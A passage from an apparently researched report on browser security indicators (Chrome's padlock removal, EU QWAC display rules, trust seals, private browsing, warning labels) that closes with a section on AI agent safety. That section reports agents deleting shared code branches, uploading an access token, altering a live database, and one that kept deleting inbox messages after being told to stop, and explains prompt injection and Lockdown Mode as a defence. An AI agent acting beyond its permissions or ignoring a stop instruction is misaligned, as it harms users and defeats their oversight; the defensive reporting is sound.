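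Von Zezschwitz and colleagues concluded that browsers could explain connection security more precisely in a panel, where there is room for words, and should make the panel easy to find. They may be right about the room, but they measured whether people felt reassured, not whether they understood the message. People may misread a reassurance in the Page Info panel just as they did in the address bar.

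A misleading message in the Page Info panel would still do less damage than one beside every address, because people rarely open the panel. In Google's experiment with the EV badge, users opened it on at most about one in 400 page loads at EV sites. This advantage shrinks if the new icon gets more people to open the panel.

### From a down arrow to the tune icon

Google started testing a replacement on users before it published the survey. Panditrao and colleagues announced in July 2021 that Chrome 93 would test a more neutral icon. Chrome would still label sites without HTTPS "Not secure". gHacks' *Google may replace the HTTPS lock icon in Chrome* (2021) described the new symbol as a down arrow. Companies could keep the padlock for their employees through a special setting, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome is making a small but vital change*.

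Google did not adopt the arrow, as the technology site Thurrott later noted. On 2 May 2023, Google announced on the Chromium Blog that Chrome would use a version of the tune icon instead. The icon consists of two short lines, each with a small circle at one end, like a pair of sliders. All three researchers who had measured the reaction to a missing padlock in the survey were among the five people who signed the announcement, which argued for removing the padlock.

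The Chrome team said it chose the tune icon because it did not suggest that a site was trustworthy, it looked more clickable than the lock, and people already associated it with settings. The team also argued that the padlock belonged to a time when encryption was rare. The padlock still appears next to the connection information in the panel that opens when a user clicks the tune icon.

Chrome 117 came out on 12 September 2023 with a redesigned interface. gHacks' *Chrome 117 is here* listed the tune icon among the changes, but iTechtics' *Google Chrome 117 Released With Malicious Extensions Warning, 16 Security Fixes* reported that its reviewer's copy of the same version still showed the lock. In December, Sjouwerman's *Missing the Lock Icon in Chrome's Address Bar?* (2023) reported that the change had apparently reached some operating systems only with Chrome 120. Google seems to have introduced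 it gradually.

Android users were to get the tune icon as well. On iPhones and iPads, Google planned to remove the padlock without replacing it, because tapping it there did nothing, according to Google's *Chrome 116 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2023). Chromium's *Lock icon removal* records that developers prepared a way to switch off the removal. Gizmodo Australia's *You cant trust your browsers lock* (2023) expected little to change for iPhone users, since they had never been able to use the icon as a button. But they had been able to see it, and most people only ever looked at the padlock. Of the survey's three versions, the one with no icon was closest to what iPhone users would get.

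### The case for keeping a familiar sign

Many of the objections were that the change would make years of advice obsolete. Owen Williams, in a post that Gizmodo Australia reproduced, called the change "SPICY" after two decades of teaching people to look for the lock. gHacks had predicted in 2021 that it would cause a lot of confusion at first, especially among visitors to financial, government or medical sites. BetaNews' *Google is changing the lock icon in Chrome* expected many users to see it as a step in the wrong direction, and the headline of TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* called the replacement "something worse".

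The certificate industry was sceptical too. Callan and Soroko (2023) discussed arguments on both sides in *Root Causes 300*, a podcast from the certificate authority Sectigo, and one of them had always thought the lock symbol "kind of obvious". The surveys suggest that this apparent obviousness was part of the problem, because people were confident about a symbol they had misread. Sectigo had a commercial interest in the outcome, as it did with the EV badge.

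Older users deserved more sympathy. National Seniors Australia's *What happened to my browser 'lock'?* told readers that Chrome had removed an icon many of them had found reassuring. Google's survey excluded everyone over 64, so it is little help in judging how older users would cope.

The critics were right that the change would have a drawback. People who had learned never to enter a card number without a padlock could no longer follow that rule in Chrome. They would have to watch for warnings instead, and few people seemed to judge sites that way in 2021, when only 6 per cent of the survey's respondents mentioned the absence of a warning as a reason to trust the shop. A secure default can protect people who have never thought about it, but it doesn't give worried customers anything to check.

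If Chrome had kept the padlock, people could have kept following the rule to look for it, but the rule still wouldn't have protected them from phishing sites, most of which had padlocks too. gHacks conceded that the long campaign to teach people this rule might have caused some of the confusion about what the padlock meant.

Supporters of the padlock could have proposed teaching users its correct meaning instead. Google said it had redesigned the icon in 2016 because people misunderstood it, and that they still misunderstood it five years later. This does not prove that education must fail, since a redesigned icon teaches users little. But a browser maker can remove a misleading icon for everyone without having to reach each user with an explanation.

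Fiona Carroll raised a different concern, that browser makers acted separately and left people with inconsistent designs. Someone who uses Chrome at work and another browser at home may still learn to look for a padlock in one and see none in the other. Carroll wanted the companies to agree on a single design.

### What happened after the removal

Google published only a brief account of its field trial. In the May 2023 announcement, Chrome's team wrote that people with the new icon opened the site controls more often and did not express the confusion that can follow a major interface change. The team gave no numbers and did not explain how it had looked for confusion. In the conference talk *What happened to the lock icon?*, Chen (2026), one of the survey's authors, referred to a 1 per cent experiment, which was probably the same trial.

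The increase in openings is encouraging because it goes against the survey, where fewer people clicked the tune icon than the padlock. But it does not show why users opened the panel or what they did next. They might have wanted to change a setting, check on a suspicious site or find out what the new symbol was.

Google published detailed figures on purchases, forms and downloads for the EV badge. It has released nothing comparable for the padlock, although its own survey gave more reason to expect a reaction. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suggested in their 2022 paper that future work could report on field experiments with the icon. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of how people behaved after Chrome replaced the padlock.

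Comparing behaviour before and after September 2023 would not isolate the effect of replacing the padlock, because the same release changed much of Chrome's appearance and redesigned its download warnings. A useful study would need a group of users who kept the padlock for a while, just as some users in the EV experiment kept the badge.

Replacing the padlock probably hurt honest sites much less than the survey implied, though the evidence is weak. There was no obvious upheaval, and online shops would almost certainly have noticed if Chrome users had become anywhere near as reluctant to order as the survey's respondents. The benefit is harder to estimate, because a modest fall in the number of people giving passwords to phishing sites could easily have gone unnoticed.

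## European law brings identity display back, 2021 to 2026

While Google was testing replacements for the padlock, the European Union was preparing to make browsers show verified company names again. On 3 June 2021 the European Commission proposed revising eIDAS, the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and related services. The revision would require browsers to recognise and display qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which state who is behind a website.

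A QWAC resembles an EV certificate, but its issuer must be a qualified trust service provider, a company that an EU member state supervises and puts on an official list. The 2014 regulation created QWACs without requiring browsers to support them, and few websites used them. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, by Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, reports that they were used mainly in financial services, where EU payments law required them. In a briefing on the proposal, the European Parliament (2023) said that the Commission hoped to increase QWAC use by making the certificates more visible, and that the idea had prompted fierce debate.

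### What Article 45 requires

The EU adopted the revised regulation in April 2024. Under Article 45, browser makers must recognise QWACs and display the identity data in them "in a user-friendly manner". Small companies are exempt for their first five years as browser makers. Under one of the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, browser makers may choose the technical means, and neither the recital nor Article 45 mentions the address bar.

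A company's QWAC must contain its name and, where it has one, its official registration number. That number would distinguish the two companies called Stripe, Inc, but only for a customer who knew which number to expect. Individuals may use a pseudonym if the certificate marks it as one. According to another recital, issuers must establish the holder's identity "with complete certainty", which is stricter than EV's promise of "reasonable assurance".

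### The dispute over who controls the trusted list

Critics objected to the display requirement, but most of the public argument was about which certificate authorities browsers would have to trust. *Can we agree on the facts about QWACs?*, an Educated Guesswork blog post written while the text was still under negotiation, describes the display requirement as bad for browsers and the loss of control over which authorities they trust as much worse.

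Any issuer that a browser trusts can create a certificate for any domain. If browsers had to accept every issuer on the EU's lists, one careless issuer could let a criminal impersonate any bank, and a government that controlled an issuer could intercept encrypted traffic. Browser makers and European supervisors had already disagreed about Certinomis, an issuer that Mozilla removed from Firefox but that stayed on the EU list.

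The argument peaked in 2023 after a draft leaked. Mozilla campaigned against the draft, and more than 500 scientists signed an open letter. Dikshit and colleagues caution that several prominent arguments from this period address drafts that differ from the final law. The adopted text says that recognising QWACs does not affect browser makers' freedom to secure connections as they think best. But it restricts how they may act against a suspect QWAC. They need substantiated concerns about a security breach or the certificate's integrity, and they must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. The supervisor can ask them to stop acting against it.

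### Whether a name helps the visitor

Dikshit and colleagues mapped the controversy over QWACs using 136 documents and interviews with 15 people, of whom six supported QWACs, five opposed them and four were neutral. They broke the statements into claims, evidence and rebuttals, and condensed these into 20 core arguments, nine for QWACs and eleven against. They could not recruit anyone from a browser maker or the Commission, so they took those positions from documents. Most of the arguments were predictions about a display that did not yet exist, and the researchers did not try to score them.

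Supporters argue that people should be able to see who is legally accountable for a website, which a domain name often doesn't reveal. The weblog's example is whitehouse.com, which never belonged to the White House. A shopper who wants to complain or sue needs the name of a legal entity. Dikshit and colleagues also connect QWACs to the duty in EU data-protection law to identify whoever processes personal data. For these purposes, a panel that interested people can open would be enough, even if the name didn't change anyone's behaviour at the checkout.

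Supporters also expect the name to protect people from phishing, but that claim is harder to defend. Critics cite the experiments on EV, especially Google's, in which hiding the badge from millions of people barely changed their behavior. The EFF, an American digital rights group, called it an "illusion" that displaying identity information would be worth the effort. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) argues for secure defaults and for alerting users only when a certificate breaks the browser's rules. It also warns that people could confuse a certificate that identifies a company with one that secures a connection, and trust the wrong thing.

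EV may have failed because its design was poor and each browser displayed the name differently. Supporters of QWACs want a standard indicator instead. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of a uniform mark that every browser displays and governments explain to the public, so the EV experiments do not rule out a benefit. But Chrome's users had years to get used to its badge before Google hid it, and the more noticeable design in the Canadian study influenced few people, so anyone who expects a new mark to do much better needs new evidence.

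Supporters have offered statistics about phishing instead. Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printer, whose subsidiary D-Trust issues QWACs, cites a university study that found over 99 per cent of phishing attacks in 2018 used sites without EV certificates. That sounds impressive until one asks how many sites had EV certificates at all. Educated Guesswork reproduces figures that researchers at Entrust and Comodo published the same year:

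| Certificate | Share of phishing sites | Share overall |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-validated | 99.82% | 94.3% |
| Organisation-validated (basic company checks) | 0.13% | 5.0% |
| Extended-validation | 0.05% | 0.7% |

By these figures, 99.95 per cent of phishing sites lacked an EV certificate, but so did 99.3 per cent of all sites, so a missing name was almost no evidence of fraud.

The regulation encourages public authorities to get QWACs. If nearly every bank and public office in Europe had one, a missing name would be more informative, but customers would still have to notice it was missing. In 2021 Chris Bailey of Entrust proposed solving this by having browsers warn people whenever they submit a form to a site with only a DV certificate. The warning would have appeared on the great majority of honest sites, so people would soon have learned to ignore it.

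### One certificate or two

In February 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute published a specification with two methods for sites to deliver QWACs and for browsers to check them (ETSI, 2025).

In the simpler one, called a 1-QWAC, the site uses the QWAC itself to secure its HTTPS connection. The browser checks the certificate under its usual rules, then checks that the issuer is on an EU list. The issuer therefore has to satisfy both the browser maker and a European government. D-Trust does, according to Dikshit and colleagues. Entrust could still issue QWACs under EU law, but it no longer satisfies both because most browser makers stopped trusting its certificates in late 2024.

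The other method, called a 2-QWAC, uses an ordinary certificate for the connection and a separate QWAC for the identity. When a customer opens her bank's site, the browser follows these steps:

1. It connects to the site and checks the ordinary certificate under its own rules.
2. It looks in the server's response for a link to a "binding" file, and downloads the file.
3. It takes the QWAC from the file and checks that the issuer is on an EU list, that the certificate is in date and that it covers the bank's domain.
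4. It checks that the holder of the QWAC's private key signed the file.
5. It checks that the file lists the ordinary certificate from the first step.
6. It displays the bank's identity.

A phisher can copy the public binding file to his own site, but he gains nothing by doing so. The QWAC inside covers the bank's domain, not his, and the file does not list his site's certificate. If a check on the QWAC fails, the browser must not display the EU's mark of qualified status, but it may still open the page normally.

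A QWAC of this second kind can't secure a connection, so a dishonest issuer could attach a false name to a site but couldn't use the QWAC to intercept its traffic. Educated Guesswork had suggested separating identification from connection security for this reason. The method largely removes the conflict over trusted lists, because browser makers still decide which issuers to trust for connections, while European governments decide who can vouch for names.

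It also creates more work for site owners, who have to obtain an extra certificate and maintain the binding, and for browser makers, who have to write code for a new header, file and type of signature (Ristić, 2025, *QWAC Technical Details Emerge*). ETSI recommends that browsers support both methods, but Ristić feared that browsers would choose different ones, leaving site owners to support both.

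The quality of the identity checks also varies. The strictest QWACs require checks similar to those for EV. A 2-QWAC follows different rules, and Dikshit and colleagues cite an assessment that its checks are weaker than the basic company checks for an organisation-validated certificate. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation's demand for complete certainty. ETSI prescribes the same mark for both, so users could not tell from the mark how thoroughly anyone had checked the name.

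Even an accurate name can appear above a page an attacker controls. Most pages load scripts, which can change anything on the page, and the browser may fetch them over a different connection. Educated Guesswork describes an attacker who controls the network and has fraudulently obtained a DV certificate for a site's domain. The attacker lets the genuine page load, so the browser shows its EV badge, and then substitutes his own script. ETSI's procedure appears to have the same weakness, because it checks only the connection that delivers the main page.

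### Where Firefox and Chrome put the name

ETSI requires browsers to display the identity data and, "if technically feasible", the EU Trust Mark, the official symbol for qualified services. It does not specify where on the screen they should appear.

Mozilla announced in *153.0 Firefox Release* on 21 July 2026 that Firefox now verifies and displays QWACs. keeler, the developer who switched the feature on, noted in *enable QWACs by default on desktop* that the change did not affect Firefox for Android. Mozilla had already added a QWAC display to Firefox Focus, a separate mobile browser, in version 150 (keeler, *qwacs ui for focus*).

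In desktop Firefox, a user needs two clicks to see the name of a qualified certificate's holder, judging by an automated test in the browser's source code on Searchfox. The test clicks the icon beside the address, then a security button in the panel that opens, and checks that the next view contains a line about the certificate's qualified status and the label "Certificate issued to:". Mozilla added the same information to another version of the panel after daleharvey requested it in *Implement QWACs in trustpanel*.

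Firefox 153 displays location access much more prominently than the legally required name, which Mozilla put where only curious users will find it. An icon in the address bar turns red whenever a site has access to the user's location, a privacy risk that users might want to act on.

Google chose a similar place. Chromium's *VerifyQWACs*, a change to the code on which Chrome is built, adds new text and an icon to the certificate row in Page Info on desktop. The change takes effect only when developers turn on a feature of the same name, and it is not clear whether Google has done so for ordinary users.

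Users hardly ever opened Page Info in Google's EV experiment, so few people will see either display. The tune icon may have led more people to open the panel, but the rate would have to be far higher before a name there could protect many people from phishing.

The *eIDAS QWAC Validator*, a Firefox add-on from the Italian government's digital agency, AgID, is closer to the old EV badge. The add-on, which had eight users in October 2025, puts a grey EU flag beside the address. When the user clicks the flag, the add-on checks the site's certificate and colours the flag if the certificate is a QWAC.

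The wording of Article 45 allows two readings. Supporters who wanted a prominent name could argue that two clicks are not "user-friendly", while browser makers can answer that the regulation lets them choose the technical means.

### The deadline and the Digital Omnibus

The regulation came into force on 20 May 2024, and Article 45 sets no separate starting date for browser makers. But compliance depends on technical standards that the Commission was supposed to choose by 21 May 2025 and adopted almost seven months late. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) makes ETSI's specification the standard for QWACs in browsers and applies from 6 January 2027. The Commission said issuers needed the intervening year for audits, but did not mention browser makers' needs.

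In practice, the deadline is therefore 6 January 2027, although a strict reader could argue that the duty to display the name already applies. Mozilla seems to think it does not apply yet, since its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) says Firefox is ready for "upcoming" requirements.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's copy of eIDAS with the proposed changes marked, shows no change to Article 45, so browsers would still have to display identity data. Browser makers that act against a suspect QWAC would have to notify the authorities through a single reporting point.

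### What browsers show in late 2026

Chrome and Firefox now put warnings about insecure connections where users will see them, and keep company names in a panel.

| | Secure page | Insecure page | Page with a QWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on desktop | Tune icon | Permission prompt before a public site opens, then "Not secure" | Text and icon in Page Info, if the feature is on |
| Firefox on desktop | Grey padlock, in the design introduced in 2019 | Crossed-out padlock | Verified name, two clicks from the address bar |

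The QWAC does not change the address bar in either browser, so a customer sees the same icon at her bank's site as at a phishing site with a free certificate.

The newest of these signs is the prompt shown before insecure pages. Google had announced it for Chrome 154 and began its full launch in October 2026. Unlike the name in a QWAC, the prompt reaches people who have never thought about certificates.

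Microsoft's Edge and Apple's Safari still had padlocks when Chrome removed its own in 2023, and both label unencrypted pages "Not secure". Article 45 also covers both browsers. Edge is built on Chromium, so Microsoft could adopt Chrome's QWAC display fairly easily, but it is unclear whether Edge or Safari shows QWACs yet.

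## Trust seals, private browsing and warning labels, 2006 to 2026

A browser displays a padlock or a verified company name only after checking a certificate. Websites also put reassuring marks on their own pages, which the browser does not check. In the 2000s one of the best known was a seal from TRUSTe, an American organisation that certified sites' privacy practices. eBay displayed it on the page where new members signed up.

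### Who applied for a trust seal

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with TRUSTe's seal were safer than sites without it. He compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings of about half a million of the most visited websites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to every form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

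| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy, by SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal, a competitor's | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Nearly 95 per cent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal passed, but sites without one were slightly more likely to pass. From the counts in the table, about 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to have it. The padlock never became a sign of dishonesty in this way, though it lost nearly all its value as a sign of honesty when phishing sites adopted HTTPS.

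Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, a term from the economics of insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are the most eager to buy a policy. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but a site that makes its money from spam gains more and will apply if the checks are easy to pass. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It charged up to $7,999 a year and earned no fee from an applicant it turned down. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One member, Maxmoolah.com, promised free gifts and passed on users' addresses, and a single sign-up brought 485 emails a week.

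TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study and called its own certification process rigorous. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This doesn't refute Edelman, because a certifier can reject 12 per cent of applicants and still have members that are worse than average if the applicants are bad enough.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules mostly required sites to disclose how they used personal data, and did not forbid adware or limit how many emails a site could send. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that if the two disagreed about a site, most users would side with SiteAdvisor. He was probably right, but his figures then reflect both lax checking and a seal that covered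 less than visitors assumed.

Sites with sign-up forms or downloads can also fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simpler sites can. When Edelman compared only sites with these features, the TRUSTe result was weaker but still statistically significant.

Edelman thought BBBOnLine did better because it examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The evidence that it did better is thin, because three bad sites out of 287 is not significantly different from the average, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate suggested it did worse. Close examination also limits a scheme's size. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog, and it closed the programme to new applicants soon after he finished a draft of the paper.

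TRUSTe's membership also appears to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 1.8 per cent of members in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that those trustworthy in 2006 always had been. He suggested that respectable founding members gave the seal a good reputation, which less respectable sites then paid to share.

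### Pictures of padlocks

The padlock pictures that Dhamija and colleagues had noticed on legitimate companies' pages were still common a few years later. For *Reinforcing bad behaviour*, Stebila (2010) visited 125 popular sites with login forms in September 2009. He found a lock or key at 29 of them, on the page or in the small logo that browsers display for a site. Some of the locks were on pages with no encryption. Locks were most common at banks, where 70 per cent of the 23 in the sample displayed one on the page.

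Six sites had paid for an EV certificate but put the login form on an unencrypted page, where the browser could not show the badge. Only five of the 125 sites avoided every misleading practice on Stebila's list, which also included overcomplicated addresses. He argued that people ignore security indicators partly because websites train them to. This is plausible, but he examined websites and did not test users.

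In *The padlock icon must die*, Hunt objected to padlock pictures even on properly encrypted pages. His example was American Express, which had a valid certificate and a padlock picture beside its login button. If the company forgot to renew the certificate, the browser would display a warning, but the picture would still be there. It was simply part of the page, unlike the browser's own padlock, which depended on a check made at each visit.

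### What "private" promises

Private browsing is a feature that users turn on themselves, and its name is misleadingly reassuring. Chrome calls it Incognito and Edge calls it InPrivate. When the user closes the window, the browser deletes that session's history and cookies, so the next person to use the computer won't see them. But websites, employers and internet providers can still observe the user much as before.

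Soghoian, in *Why private browsing modes do not deliver real privacy* (2011), argued that people were likely to expect too much of private browsing simply because of its name. He considered a more accurate name but admitted that one mentioning "mildly inquisitive local attackers" would be awkward. Even Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once recommended Chrome's Incognito mode to people who did not want federal and state authorities to track them.

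Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, tested whether browsers' explanations corrected such beliefs. They asked 460 Americans to imagine a new browser called Onyx and showed each of them one of 13 versions of the text that appears when a user opens a private window. Twelve came from real browsers, with the browser's name changed, and the researchers wrote a deliberately vague one for comparison. Participants then predicted what would happen to a man called Brian in 20 situations.

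| Mistaken belief about private mode | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Google won't save the searches of a user logged in to a Google account | 56.3% |
| Websites can't estimate the user's location | 40.2% |
| An employer can't track browsing on its own network | 37.0% |
| It protects better against viruses and other malware | 27.1% |
| Websites can't see the user's IP address (the computer's address on the internet) | 25.2% |
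| The government can't track browsing | 22.6% |
| The internet provider can't track browsing | 22.0% |

Almost nobody made the same mistakes about tracking in ordinary browsing. Only 1.1 per cent thought an employer couldn't track that, so the errors came from beliefs about private mode and not from general ignorance of the internet. Participants also understood the effects of private mode that they could see for themselves. About 95 per cent knew that it keeps pages out of the browser's history menu, but they had no similar way to check what an employer or Google could record. One participant had tried to find out by searching in private mode and checking whether Google later suggested the same search. It didn't, and she wrongly concluded that Google had kept no record.

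The explanations helped little overall. On the 14 questions that had the same correct answer for every browser, people who read the vague text averaged 10.4 correct. Those who read Chrome's current or previous desktop text averaged 11.1 and 11.3, and only these two texts did significantly better than the vague one. People who read Opera's text for phones, "your secrets are safe", which gave the study its title, averaged 9.9.

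Wording could matter a great deal on particular questions, though. The desktop texts for Firefox and Brave stated that private mode does not hide a user from their employer or internet provider, but the phone versions left this out.

| Wrongly believed that private mode stops tracking by | Firefox, desktop text | Firefox, phone text | Brave, desktop text | Brave, phone text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
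| The internet provider | 5.9% | 37.1% | 5.4% | 33.3% |
| An employer | 17.1% | 45.7% | 13.5% | 50.0% |

Only about 35 people read each text, but all four differences are statistically significant. Firefox's phone text also advertised "tracking protection", which blocks some advertising trackers, and Wu and colleagues thought that readers took the phrase to include tracking by employers and internet providers. That may explain part of the gap. But 40.5 per cent of people who read the vague text also believed that an employer couldn't track them, so the phone texts may just have failed to change a belief that readers already held. The vague text isn't a perfectly neutral comparison, since it said that Onyx "protects your privacy and keeps you safe".

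Telling users plainly who can still watch them is therefore the most promising remedy, and it works much better than describing the feature in general terms. But it can also create new misunderstandings. The desktop texts for Firefox and Brave mentioned that downloaded files stay on the computer, and 77 per cent of those who read the Firefox text and 62 per cent of those who read the Brave text then wrongly assumed that most browsers would also keep the files in their list of downloads. Only 32 per cent of those who read the vague text made that mistake. The explanations would probably work less well in ordinary use, because the researchers told all participants to read them and let them look again while answering.

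Later research also found that people misunderstood private mode. Most of the 20 people interviewed for *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* had a wrong idea of how it worked, and Cranor and Habib's *Private browsing* identified anonymity as a common false expectation. These beliefs could do more harm than a misread padlock because people turn private mode on deliberately. One of Wu's participants used it for protection when visiting "questionable" sites, although it does not protect against malware. Taking more risk because one feels protected is called risk compensation, and it can cancel out some or all of the benefit of a real protection. Wu and colleagues asked about beliefs, so they could not measure how often people behaved this way.

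### The Incognito lawsuit

In June 2020 a group of users sued Google in a federal court in California over data that its advertising and analytics tools had collected from other companies' websites while people visited them in private mode. Google argued in the case, Brown v. Google, that users had consented. In August 2023 the judge refused to end the case in Google's favour, because the company had never explicitly told users that it collected their data in this mode.

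The two sides settled that December and filed the terms in April 2024. Google agreed to delete or anonymise billions of records and to explain its data collection more clearly. It also agreed to let Incognito users block third-party cookies by default for five years. Advertisers use these cookies to follow people between sites. Users received no money from the settlement but could still sue for damages individually. Because the case never went to trial, no jury decided whether Google had misled anyone.

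The Chrome text that Wu and colleagues tested in 2017 was one of the two best in the experiment. It listed websites, employers, schools and internet providers as parties that might still see a user's activity. It did not list Google, the company at the centre of the lawsuit, although Google's tools ran on many of those websites. In early 2024 Google added itself to the explanation but kept the name Incognito.

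### The implied truth effect

Replacing reassuring marks with warnings avoids many of these problems, but people may also draw conclusions from the absence of a warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began marking some false stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so they might have verified an unmarked story or never looked at it.

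In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half the participants saw no marks, and the others saw the "Disputed" mark on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mark lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without the mark, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases are tiny, about 0.01 each, but with so many participants the overall effect was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

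The second experiment used a much more obvious mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The researchers asked 1,568 social media users whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
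|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" stamp nearly halved people's willingness to share a false headline, but it made them more willing to share false headlines without the stamp (the implied truth effect). In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38 per cent said they thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced this to 16 per cent and removed the implied truth effect.

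People who trusted the unstamped headlines more had good reason to. In that group, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines each person saw were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The researchers had also told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75 per cent of the headlines. Trusting unstamped headlines misled people only on the four false ones that the checkers had missed.

Pennycook and colleagues found that the implied truth effect was about a third as large as the warning's effect on marked headlines. They calculated that warnings would increase belief in false news overall if fact-checkers marked fewer than a third of false headlines. Their ratio puts the break-even point closer to a quarter, where one marked headline offsets three unmarked ones. Both figures assume that the implied truth effect stays the same size when warnings are rare, but the researchers expected it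 to shrink if people knew that most headlines had not been checked.

### Later tests on headlines and AI images

Clayton, Blair and colleagues did not find this effect in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2019). "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags made people doubt the headlines that carried them, but did not change belief in unlabelled headlines, true or false. The two results may not conflict, because an effect as small as the one in Pennycook's first experiment would be easy to miss. But a general warning about misleading news, attached to no particular story, did make people less likely to believe true headlines.

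Labels on AI-generated images have produced results closer to Pennycook's. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political posts. When only some of the AI images had labels, people thought the unlabelled content looked more authentic. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims, apparently because people confused the origin of the picture with the accuracy of the text. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, describes a survey in which people relied heavily on whether an image had a label and were more likely to believe unlabelled content, even when it was false.

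The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but the effect's size varies with the label and the question. Nearly all this evidence comes from surveys in which people judged one item after another. Someone scrolling through a real news feed may pay less attention to labels, and so infer less from a missing one.

### Why a missing warning can mislead

The main objection to relying on warnings alone is that the trust an unmarked item deserves depends on what share of bad items the warnings catch, which users rarely know. Suppose that half of 100 items are bad and that warnings never appear on good ones. If the warnings catch 10 per cent of the bad items, 95 items remain unmarked and 53 per cent of them are good. If they catch 90 per cent, 55 remain and 91 per cent are good. An unmarked item looks the same in both cases, so a user who assumes the warnings catch 90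 per cent when they catch only 10 will be badly overconfident.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to Chrome's "Not secure" label, as long as users take the label to be about encryption. The browser can check the connection of every page it opens, so a missing label is good evidence that the connection is encrypted. Phishing warnings are different, because a browser can warn only about the fraudulent sites it has detected. A visitor to a new phishing site with a valid certificate sees neither warning and may conclude that the site is honest, as some of Jackson's participants seem to have done.

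One solution, suggested by Pennycook's "TRUE" stamps, is to mark what has passed a check as well as what has failed. But this brings back the positive indicator. Someone has to check every applicant, bad sites have a reason to seek the mark, and anyone can copy it onto a page. It also hurts legitimate items that nobody has checked yet. With both stamps in use, people's willingness to share unstamped true headlines was 35.2 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent when there were no stamps.

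## Safety badges and risk labels on AI agents, 2025 to 2026

### What an agent can do that a web page cannot

The browser keeps a fraudulent web page from reading a visitor's files or email, so the fraudster usually has to persuade her to type something in. An AI agent's user has already given it access to a mailbox, a folder or an online account, and it can act there without further help from her. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, notes that most research on trust covers systems that recommend or inform. When a system acts, the user also has to judge whether it should have taken the action at all.

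Programmers keep old versions of their code, so a bad edit inside a project is usually easy to reverse. But nobody can take back a sent email or a published password, and a deleted file may have no copy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a log of incidents involving its own agents and lists some of them in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches from a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

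*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. No software enforced her instruction to confirm, so it depended on the model to follow it.

Products restrain agents mainly with fixed rules or with a second AI model that checks their actions. A fixed rule, such as an operating system blocking a program from writing outside one folder, applies the same way every time but can't distinguish a sensible email from a disastrous one. A second model can consider the circumstances of each action, but it sometimes judges wrongly. Users can rarely tell from a mode's name which kind of protection it uses.

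### Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI announced a positive indicator, Lockdown Mode, and a negative one, the Elevated Risk label. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented both as responses to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file and the AI system follows them as if they came from its user. Lockdown Mode was at first available only on plans for large organisations, schools, healthcare and teachers, where administrators assigned it to particular people. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal and small-business accounts, whose users can turn it on in their security settings.

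An attacker who wants to steal data by prompt injection has to get instructions in and then get the data out. Lockdown Mode targets the second step by limiting the requests that ChatGPT can send to outside computers, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
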